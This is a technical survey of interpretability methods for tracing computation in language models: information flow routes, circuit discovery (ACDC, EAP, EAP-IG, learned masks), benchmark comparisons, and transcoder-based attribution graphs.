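Rollout and flow give the residual stream a fixed weight of one half, and neither includes the MLPs. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, built a graph that includes both and measured each edge's contribution on the prompt. Each token has two nodes per layer, one for its vector after attention and one for its vector after the MLP. The first node has an attention edge from the previous vector of every visible token and a residual stream edge from the token's own previous vector. The second has one edge for the MLP's output and one for the residual stream.

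The vector at every node is thus a sum of the vectors on its incoming edges. As in the graphs of Elhage and colleagues, the attention weights count as constants, so an attention edge carries α · f(x) for each head. The remaining problem is how to divide a sum of vectors into shares. Ferrando and Voita measure how close each part z is to the whole sum y:

closeness(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The share of z is its closeness divided by the total closeness of all the parts.

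As an example, let the residual stream supply (3, 1), one earlier token (1, 2) and another earlier token (0, −1). The sum is (4, 2), and its size is 6. The stream's vector is 2 away from the sum, so its closeness is 4. The first token's vector is 3 away, so its closeness is 3. The other token's vector is 7 away, which is more than 6, so its closeness is 0. The shares are 4/7, 3/7 and 0. A measure based only on length would have given the last token a positive share, even though its vector points against the sum. But giving such vectors a share of 0 means the graph leaves out parts of the model that mainly suppress something, and suppression can be an important step in a computation.

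Extracting the routes then takes one run of the model and a search backwards:

1. Start at the node for the vector from which the model makes its prediction, at the top of the last position.
2. Calculate the share of every edge that enters the node.
3. Keep the edges whose share exceeds a threshold and add the nodes they come from.
4. Repeat for each new node until no new nodes appear.

For attention, Ferrando and Voita calculate a share for each head and each earlier token, discard the shares below the threshold, rescale the rest, and add up those from heads that connect the same two positions. They use thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04.

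The threshold compares an edge only with the other edges into the same node, so it can remove edges that matter collectively and keep edges that matter little. If 40 earlier tokens each supply 2% of a vector, a threshold of 0.03 removes them all, even though together they supply 80% of it. An edge that supplies 5% of a node survives even if that node supplies only 5% of the next one, which makes the edge's share of the vector two steps up only 0.25%. The shares also measure contributions to the whole vector, not to the predicted word's score, so a head can have a large share even if the information it writes is irrelevant to the next word.

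### What the routes showed in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita first tried prompts for which other researchers had already worked out circuits in GPT-2. One had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". The routes included most of the heads in the known circuit, but also several that appeared for almost any text, such as those that attend to the previous token. When they subtracted the results for similar prompts with three different names, most of these general heads disappeared.

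The earlier researchers found their circuits by activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from a contrasting prompt and measures how the output changes. Ferrando and Voita argue that the results depend too much on the choice of contrasting prompt. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to continue with a number above 32. A previous study used prompts whose first year ended in 01 as the contrast. The relevant heads stayed just as active in the routes for those prompts, presumably because the model still had to avoid 00. They became less important when the first year ended in 00. This is a fair criticism of the 01 contrast, but Ferrando and Voita also needed contrasting prompts to separate task-specific heads from general ones.

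Their method doesn't need a contrasting prompt, so they could run it on ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in their layers, as were heads that join the pieces of a split word. Some heads mattered only for one kind of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for general web text, and some of the heads specific to computer code raised the scores of words such as "return" and "iOS".

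They also found an odd pattern at the first full stop of a text. Attention and the MLPs contributed almost nothing to the vector at this position except in the first and last few layers, and at later positions the model treated the full stop like the special token that marks the start of a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". A table of attention weights would not have shown this, because it doesn't record how much the attention output changed the vector.

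On 50 prompts of the Mary and John type, the method took 5 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 8 minutes for the 2023 automatic circuit discovery method, which uses patching. However, patching shows whether changing a component changes the answer, while the routes show how much of each vector a component supplied. A researcher can use the routes to choose which components to test.

### LM Transparency Tool

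*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a viewer for these graphs. Token positions run across the screen and layers upwards, with circles for vectors, green lines for attention and purple squares for MLPs. Users can click above a token to see the routes behind the model's prediction there, and change the threshold to show more or fewer edges.

Clicking on a line shows the heads behind it, with a table of attention weights and a table of contributions for each head. The weights in a row add up to 1, whereas the contributions add up to the head's share of the vector. A head that attends strongly to one token but adds almost nothing to the vector therefore has a high weight in the first table and small contributions in the second. Clicking on a purple square lists the neurons that contributed most. For any circle, the tool can also apply the logit lens,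 which multiplies the vector by the model's final matrix to show which words the model would predict from it at that stage.

The viewer gets its intermediate values from TransformerLens. Tufanov and colleagues tested the viewer on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Researchers can build the graph without the interface by calling `build_full_graph` with a model and a threshold, which lets them process many prompts in a loop.

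### InTraVisTo's Sankey diagrams

Another viewer, *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), starts with the full flow at the output and divides it among the parts below, layer by layer, all the way down. It displays the result as a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band is proportional to the amount flowing through it. Readers can therefore compare edges at different nodes, not only those at the same node.

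At each position, the share that goes to attention depends on the length of the vector a that attention added and the length of the stream vector x to which it was added:

attention share = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖x‖).

The MLP reads from the position it writes to, so its share of the flow returns to that position before the next division. The attention share is spread over the visible tokens in proportion to the attention weights, averaged over heads. The flow that reaches a token in the layer below is the sum of what came down its own residual stream and what came from later tokens through attention.

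In the two-token example, suppose that the second layer's attention vector has length 1 and its stream vector has length 3. Attention then receives a quarter of the flow, and 0.8 of that quarter goes to token 1. Token 1 gets 0.2 of the total and token 2 keeps 0.8, whereas rollout, which always gives attention half, gave them 0.4 and 0.6. Measuring attention's share is an improvement, but Brunello and colleagues still use raw weights to divide that share between the tokens. The objection from Kobayashi and colleagues applies to this step, and a token with a large weight and a short vector will get too wide a band.

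A diagram of all 32 layers of a model would be very tall, and the paper's example shows only the top five. Users can choose to show only the few largest attention bands at each node. Node labels give the words that each vector most resembles.

Brunello and colleagues used the tool to examine a mistake by Mistral 7B, a small open model. Asked to write 13843234 in reverse, it produced 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position of the first wrong digit, the MLP in layer 29 of 32 wrote something resembling the correct "8", but the model output "3". In the diagram, this MLP accounted for 1.7% of the flow, and the other contributions in the layer were at least 1.8%. The researchers suggest that the model computed the right digit and then lost it. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence for that, especially from a single prompt.

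They also used InTraVisTo to intervene, replacing the component for "3" with one for "8" inside the model and letting the model continue. The two digits came out in the right order, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end. Pushing a vector towards "8" makes an "8" more likely whatever caused the original mistake, so the repair does not confirm their account of what went wrong in layer 29.

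## Component graphs of heads and MLP layers

Unlike an information-flow graph, a component graph comes from experiments in which researchers change what one attention head or MLP layer passes to another and measure how the model's output changes. Each head or MLP layer is one node, which usually covers all token positions.

### Why every component connects to every later one

Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can write out in full what each component reads from it. If z(u) is the output of component u, a later component v reads

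input(v) = Σ z(u), summed over every component u before v,

where the embedding also counts as a component. Each term in the sum is an edge. A head in the last layer therefore has an edge from every head in the first layer, and researchers can change that one term without touching the others.

Most of this research uses GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. With the embedding and the output, that makes 158 nodes. Each head reads the stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, and these count as separate edges. With layers numbered from 0, 13ℓ components and the embedding come before layer ℓ.

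| Edges into | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 heads × 3 inputs × (1 + 13ℓ), summed over the layers | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 1 + 13ℓ + the 12 heads of the same layer, summed over the layers | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 embedding + 144 heads + 12 MLPs | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total of 32,491 edges. Some papers report 32,923, which is three more for each head, or 432 in all. They probably also count the links from each head's queries, keys and values to the head itself. By the same calculation, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have about 1.6 million edges.

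### Patching nodes and edges

Activation patching tests whether a component matters. It needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt that differs in one important detail, and a metric for the behaviour. For the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted version could replace the second "John" with "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The metric could be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The test then has four steps:

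1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one and let all later components recompute.
4. Take the change in the metric as the component's score.

Edge patching changes only what one component receives from another. To test the edge from u to v, researchers replace z(u) with its corrupted value in v's input, while all other components still receive the clean value. The resulting change in v's output carries through to everything after v. The score therefore covers every route that continues from v, not just one route from input to output.

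The corrupted prompt determines what such a graph can show. Some components may help the model predict that a name comes next. Both prompts call for a name, so these components produce nearly the same output in both runs, and patching them changes almost nothing. The resulting graph shows why the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" but not why it predicted a name.

### A circuit drawn by hand

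Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), for the best-known circuit diagram of a language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). They found the edges by path patching, which, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, restricts the change to a chosen path and leaves the rest of the network alone. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

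| Group | What the heads do on the prompt |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Look from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | Use this information to find the place just after the first "John", which also marks the name as repeated |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring the mark to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
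| Name movers | Look from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when researchers disable the main name movers |

One reads the diagram backwards from the output. The name movers write directly to the output, and their most important incoming edges run from the S-inhibition heads to their queries. Queries affect only where a head attends, so the S-inhibition heads must influence which name the name movers select. The S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name. Read forwards, the diagram shows a procedure that finds the names, rules out the one that occurred twice, and outputs the other.

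Researchers couldn't have worked this out from the arrows alone. They also had to check the attention weights to see where each head attended, and the heads' outputs to see which words they promoted. The diagram is readable partly because it has one box per group. When the developers of ACDC, an automatic method, wrote out the same circuit with separate heads, MLPs, queries, keys and values, it had 1,041 edges. Running only this circuit gave "Mary" a lead of 3.24 over "John", compared with 4.11 in the full model.

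In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found support for the order of the steps. They extracted whole paths for individual skills from automatically made graphs of GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the paths for inhibition contained those for induction, which contained those for attending to the previous token. They also argue that graphs made from ordinary text mix several skills. For example, prompts that test repetition may also contain arithmetic, and the graph will then include parts of the model that do arithmetic.

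### ACDC

It takes a lot of work to find a circuit by hand. Path patching alone needs four forward passes to test one edge, according to Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*. In 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the search for edges. It measures the damage by KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The algorithm works as follows:

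1. Start with the full graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what they carry with the corrupted value.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until every node has had its turn.

Removed edges keep their corrupted values during later tests, so each decision depends on earlier ones. If two heads supply the same information and either would be enough, ACDC can remove the one it tests first without damage, but must then keep the other. The order of testing therefore determines which head ends up in the graph. In one of the paper's experiments, the order changed the result.

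On prompts about the year in which a war ended, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the IOI task, one run took 8 minutes and kept nine heads, all among the 26 already known to be in the circuit. That run did not separate queries, keys and values, so by the calculation above it had only 11,611 edges to test.

That run missed the negative name movers. These heads work against the right answer, so a search for components that help the model tends to drop them. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them but kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including some from heads outside the known circuit. It is unclear whether those heads are mistakes, because the known circuit may be incomplete.

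### Estimating all the scores at once

ACDC tests edges one by one, so the number of forward passes grows with the number of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use gradients to estimate what patching would have done. Let M be the metric, z(u) the clean output of u and z′(u) its corrupted output. Patching the edge from u to v changes the input of v by z′(u) − z(u). For a small change, the effect on M is roughly the change times the gradient:

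score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂M/∂input(v).

This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), is fast because all edges into v share the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 445 inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the output), and one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Two forward passes record the clean and corrupted outputs, which are the only other values needed to compute all 32,491 edge scores. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

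The estimate can be poor when the change is large. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric equals this number up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the metric is flat at 2, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of 0. If the metric is KL divergence, EAP gives every edge a score of 0, because KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed and all its gradients are zero. EAP therefore needs a different metric.

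Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. The variant, EAP-IG, mixes the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps:

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · average of ∂M/∂input(v) over the m blends.

They found that five steps were enough. If the number in the example rises evenly with the blend, the five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average gradient is 0.4. The score is therefore −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

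Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP recovered hand-drawn circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, since choosing edges only requires getting the most important ones roughly right. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone in their test.

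Hanna and colleagues used a stricter test than similarity to a hand-drawn circuit. They ran GPT-2 small with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is now the circuit's score on the metric, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had overlooked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges left, so they received only corrupted input. EAP-IG found that edge. On the IOI task, however, neither version got beyond about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

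### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and edge patching score each edge as if the rest of the graph were intact. A third approach trains a mask with one on-off switch per edge, so that the switches adapt to each other. In Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, every switch has a learnable number l:

s = σ((l + noise) / t),

where σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and t controls how abruptly it does so. The edge is on if s is above 0.5 and off otherwise. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of s in its place. The training objective has three parts: the circuit should give the same answer as the full model, the rest of the model should be reduced to guessing, and few switches should stay on. The method can also mask individual weights inside the components.

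Yu and colleagues set removed edges to zero instead of to corrupted values. They argue that a corrupted value still carries most of the information the two prompts share, which lets an incomplete circuit pass the test. When they used zeros, the circuits that earlier researchers had found by patching performed close to chance. The usual objection to zeros is that components never receive such inputs in normal use, so the model may fail because of the zeros rather than because the circuit is incomplete.

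ACDC worked better with zeros in some experiments and with corrupted values in others. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built from known programs, it found the exact circuit when it used zeros but did poorly when it used corrupted values. On the Python task, zeros gave a larger circuit than corrupted values did (177 edges instead of 98), and it matched the model much less well. Circuits found by patching are meant to explain only the difference between two prompts, so a circuit that fails with zeros may still be right about that difference.

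Learned masks are also expensive, because every training step needs at least one forward and one backward pass. These are the approximate costs for one batch of prompts on GPT-2 small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | About 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | Up to one per edge | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | About 6 | 5 |
| Learned masks | At least one per training step, often for hundreds of steps or more | The same |

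### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks and models. One of its measures is the distance between the behaviour of the circuits and that of the full model, where 0 is a perfect match. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues report these distances for GPT-2 small and for Qwen2.5, a newer open model:

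| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching edges separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whole paths (IPE) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

EAP-IG is the only method that did well in all three columns. The version in the table blends the components' outputs instead of the prompts' embeddings, which takes longer. On Qwen2.5, patching edges separately did much worse than EAP, which only estimates the results of patching, so exact scores for single edges evidently don't guarantee a good circuit. Information flow routes scored close to random on Qwen2.5, probably because they measure contributions to whole vectors and not to the answer.

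The last row shows the method that Brunello and colleagues propose. It scores complete paths from input to output and removes only what travels along the chosen path. A model has far too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and extends only paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. On GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the IOI circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it did badly on Qwen2.5 because the search found too few edges for a model with more layers.

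The benchmark also scores how well circuits perform the task. Circuits found by patching edges separately scored 2.30 for GPT-2, while the full model would score 1. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components such as the negative name movers, so a high score on this measure doesn't mean that the graph represents the model accurately.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer comparison of six methods on the IOI task with GPT-2 small, choosing nodes instead of edges. The first two columns give the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserved when the rest of the model had corrupted values or zeros. The third compares each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes with 15 heads from the known circuit.

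| Method | Corrupted values | Zeros | Known heads in top 15 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP (chooses its own blends) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit (learned masks) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T (no gradients) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Its circuit preserved most of the behaviour, but 12 of its top 15 nodes were MLPs and none were known heads. In another experiment at the same setting, the circuits kept 70% of all nodes, so the known heads may well be in CD-T's circuit but ranked lower. Keeping that much of the model also makes it easier to preserve a behaviour. ACDC scored low partly because Seth and colleagues had to convert its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

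### What CircuitKIT saves and draws

Seth and colleagues made this comparison with CircuitKIT, a Python library they released in July 2026. It builds on TransformerLens and offers 13 methods, six of which they consider stable. A user names a model, a task and a method, for example with `Pipeline("gpt2", task="ioi")` followed by `pipe.discover(algorithm="eap-ig", level="node")`.

Every method saves its result in the same format, `CircuitScores`. The file records the model, the task, the method and its settings, whether the units are nodes or neurons, and a score for each unit. A user can reload a circuit without searching for it again, or change the cut-off to get a smaller one. CircuitKIT puts the results of the faithfulness tests in a separate report, which it can save as JSON.

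The command `visualize_circuit` turns the scores into a self-contained web page. Colour distinguishes heads from MLPs, larger nodes have higher scores, and fainter edges have lower ones. The reader can zoom in, point at a node for details, hide edges below a chosen score, and show or hide the removed nodes. Another mode compares two circuits side by side, which is useful because repeated searches do not always find the same circuit. The reader can also use an editor to add and remove nodes and edges by hand.

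### What the components compute

In a component graph with unsigned scores, a name mover and a negative name mover can both appear as large nodes of the same colour with strong edges to the output, even though the name mover raises the score of "Mary" and the negative name mover lowers it. Signed scores would show this difference, but not that both heads attend to a name and change that name's score. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the heads' attention weights and outputs, preferably on many prompts.

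MLPs are harder to interpret than heads because they have no attention weights to look at. A component graph shows each MLP as one node, though in GPT-2 small each contains 3,072 neurons. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which EAP overlooked, is important for many tasks, but the graph doesn't show what this MLP does with the words it receives. Finding out requires smaller nodes, such as neurons or learned features.

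## Attribution graphs built from features

An attribution graph divides each MLP into features and gives each feature a node. To draw an edge from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it, researchers have to work out how the first affects the second through thousands of neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so its response to a change depends on the rest of the prompt.

### Transcoders

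Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by training a substitute for the MLP. A transcoder receives the MLP's input vector x and learns to produce the same output:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each number in z is the activation of one feature. Every feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream when active. MLP neurons work in much the same way, but a transcoder has more features than the MLP has neurons, and few of them are active at once. Training minimises

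loss = ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ · (sum of all activations in z).

The first term makes the transcoder accurate and the second keeps most features inactive. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

An older type of network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), also finds features, but it rewrites a single vector as a sum of features and doesn't imitate the step from an MLP's input to its output. Suppose an SAE feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP on one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this result applies only to that prompt. On other prompts, Polish surnames might not have this effect, or English surnames might have it too. With transcoders, the strength of the direct connection between two features is the same on every prompt. Transcoder features are also about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on a small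 open model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the method in March 2025 with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over features from several layers:

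ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ,

where a(k) contains the activations of the features that read at layer k. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" describes cross-layer transcoders trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. The largest one for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute. The paper estimates that training 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, and that 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours.

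### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model substitutes a transcoder reconstruction for every MLP and keeps the original attention layers. An error in an early layer changes what all later layers receive, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model for 18L on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. The two models agreed on the most likely token in 50% of cases.

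This is remarkable for a model without any of its original MLPs, but a graph of the replacement model would often explain a different answer from the one the original model gave. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

1. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction.
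2. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

On this prompt, all of the local replacement model's activations and logits exactly match the original model's. Adding back the errors guarantees this match however poor the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence that both models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point. The tangent to y = x² at x = 3 gives the correct value of 9 there, but at x = 4 it gives 15 instead of 16. Likewise, the local replacement model may respond differently from the original when researchers change something inside it.

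### Four kinds of node

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model's run on one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | An input token | No | Yes |
| Feature | An active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of an MLP's output at one position that the features don't reproduce | No | Yes |
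| Output | The logit of a possible next token | Yes | No |

If an MLP writes (2, 1) to the stream and the features reconstruct (1.8, 0.7), the error node writes the remaining (0.2, 0.3). Graphs with a separate transcoder for each layer need error nodes too. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process both images and text, calculates the error nodes from stored MLP outputs.

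Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method doesn't explain where the missing part came from, so a reader who traces a path back to one can't go further. This limitation matters most on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the features for refusal.

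Attribution graphs have no nodes for inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain the model's output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

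The output nodes also limit a graph to what affected the next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced the logit with the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. They studied toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and compared the features found only in the probe's graph with those found only in the next-token graph. Removing the probe-only features lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted tokens. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed every predicted token but barely affected the score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features also changed a quarter of the tokens. A next-token graph can therefore omit concepts that the model represents internally but that don't affect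 the next token.

### Calculating an edge

The edge formula follows from the residual stream being a sum. A target feature t has an encoder vector e(t) and reads the stream x by calculating the dot product h(t) = e(t) · x. If a source feature s with activation a(s) and decoder vector d(s) has written to the stream at the same position, then x contains the term a(s) · d(s). This term contributes

edge(s → t) = a(s) × [d(s) · e(t)].

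The part in square brackets is the virtual weight. In the Michael Jordan example, this is the connection strength of 0.75 between M and B. If M's decoder vector is (1, 0.5) and B's encoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), their dot product is 0.75. Multiplying this by M's activation of 2 gives an edge of 1.5.

If the target is at a later position, an attention head has to carry the source's vector there. With frozen attention weights, the head only multiplies the vector by two constants, its weight A(i, j) and its OV matrix:

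edge(s → t) = a(s) × A(i, j) × [W_OV · d(s)] · e(t).

Suppose a head at "of" attends to "Jordan" with weight 0.6, its OV matrix turns (1, 0.5) into (0.5, 1), and a feature at "of" has the encoder vector (0, 1). The edge from M to this feature is 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

The vector may also pass through several heads in successive layers, and a cross-layer feature writes a different vector at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues add up all these routes:

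edge(s → t) = a(s) × Σ d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e(t), summed over the layers ℓ from the source's own up to the one before the target,

where d(s, ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and the matrix J(ℓ) combines all routes from there to the target through heads and the residual stream. Routes through other features don't count because those features have edges of their own.

As x is the sum of everything that earlier nodes wrote, the input of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

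h(t) = Σ edge(s → t), summed over all sources s.

A feature's input on the prompt is the sum of the edges into it, plus a constant if the transcoder has a bias. Without a bias, if B receives 1.5 from M, 0.4 from an error node and −0.3 from another feature, its input is 1.6. With a threshold of 1, B's activation is also 1.6, but with a threshold of 2, B would be inactive and not appear in the graph. The scores in a component graph needn't add up in this way, because each comes from a separate experiment or an estimate of one.

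Dunefsky and colleagues used the same calculation in 2024, with one transcoder per layer. They started from one feature, kept only its largest contributors, and did the same for each contributor until they had a set of paths. Ameisen and colleagues usually calculate all the edges before pruning the graph. They also added the error nodes.

### The cost of a graph

One backward pass gives the weights of all the edges into one target. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector and runs back through the model, with the MLPs blocked and the attention weights and normalisation factors held constant. At each earlier layer and position, it produces a vector that shows how strongly the target would respond to anything written there. The weight of the edge from a source is the dot product of this vector with the source's decoder vector, multiplied by the source's activation.

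The number of backward passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 4,700. If the features were spread evenly over layers and positions, roughly a quarter of the 22 million ordered pairs, or over 5 million, could have an edge, because a source must be in an earlier layer and can't be at a later position. To save time on long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and calculate incoming edges only for the nodes with the most influence on it so far.

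### Cross-layer features, per-layer features and neurons

Cross-layer transcoders produce graphs with shorter paths than per-layer ones do, so there are fewer steps to interpret. In two graphs of 18L's run on the same prompt, each made with 10 million features, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

Much of the difference comes from repetition. In many models, residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer. Normalisation divides each vector by its size, so anything written early shrinks unless later layers write it again. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L should continue with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features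 in layer 1 replaced the whole path by writing directly to the later layers.

This also makes tracing more reliable. If a per-layer transcoder lacks a suitable feature at one step, the path ends there, whereas a cross-layer feature can write directly to later layers. But if the original model does strengthen the signal step by step, the collapsed graph misrepresents how it works. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country kept strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this exchange, so a reader would conclude that the model finished processing Copenhagen after layer 1, even if it depended on what later layers added. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the exchange takes place in the original model.

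Cross-layer features also need more decoder vectors than per-layer features, about nine times as many in an 18-layer model. But Ameisen and colleagues found that they did as well as per-layer features or better, depending on the measure, with the same training compute, because fewer of them are needed for the same quality. Graphs built from cross-layer features also depended less on error nodes.

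Raw neurons require no training and leave no reconstruction error, but in Ameisen and colleagues' tests they did much worse than both kinds of transcoder. Arora and colleagues object that these tests set all neurons below a certain activation to zero. They say the obvious comparison would have been to keep all the neurons and trace them the same way as features. They also criticise other earlier comparisons for using the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of neuron activations. The output vector has one entry per dimension of the stream, and nothing makes a single entry meaningful. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neuron activations are more likely to correspond to something the model computes. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries.

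Arora and colleagues' other improvement is an attribution method called RelP. It multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, but calculates the gradient with parts of the nonlinear functions frozen. Llama's neurons multiply two numbers, which would normally cause double counting. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 each time, or 24 in total. RelP halves the gradients, so the attribution to each number is 6. RelP selected better neurons with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten.

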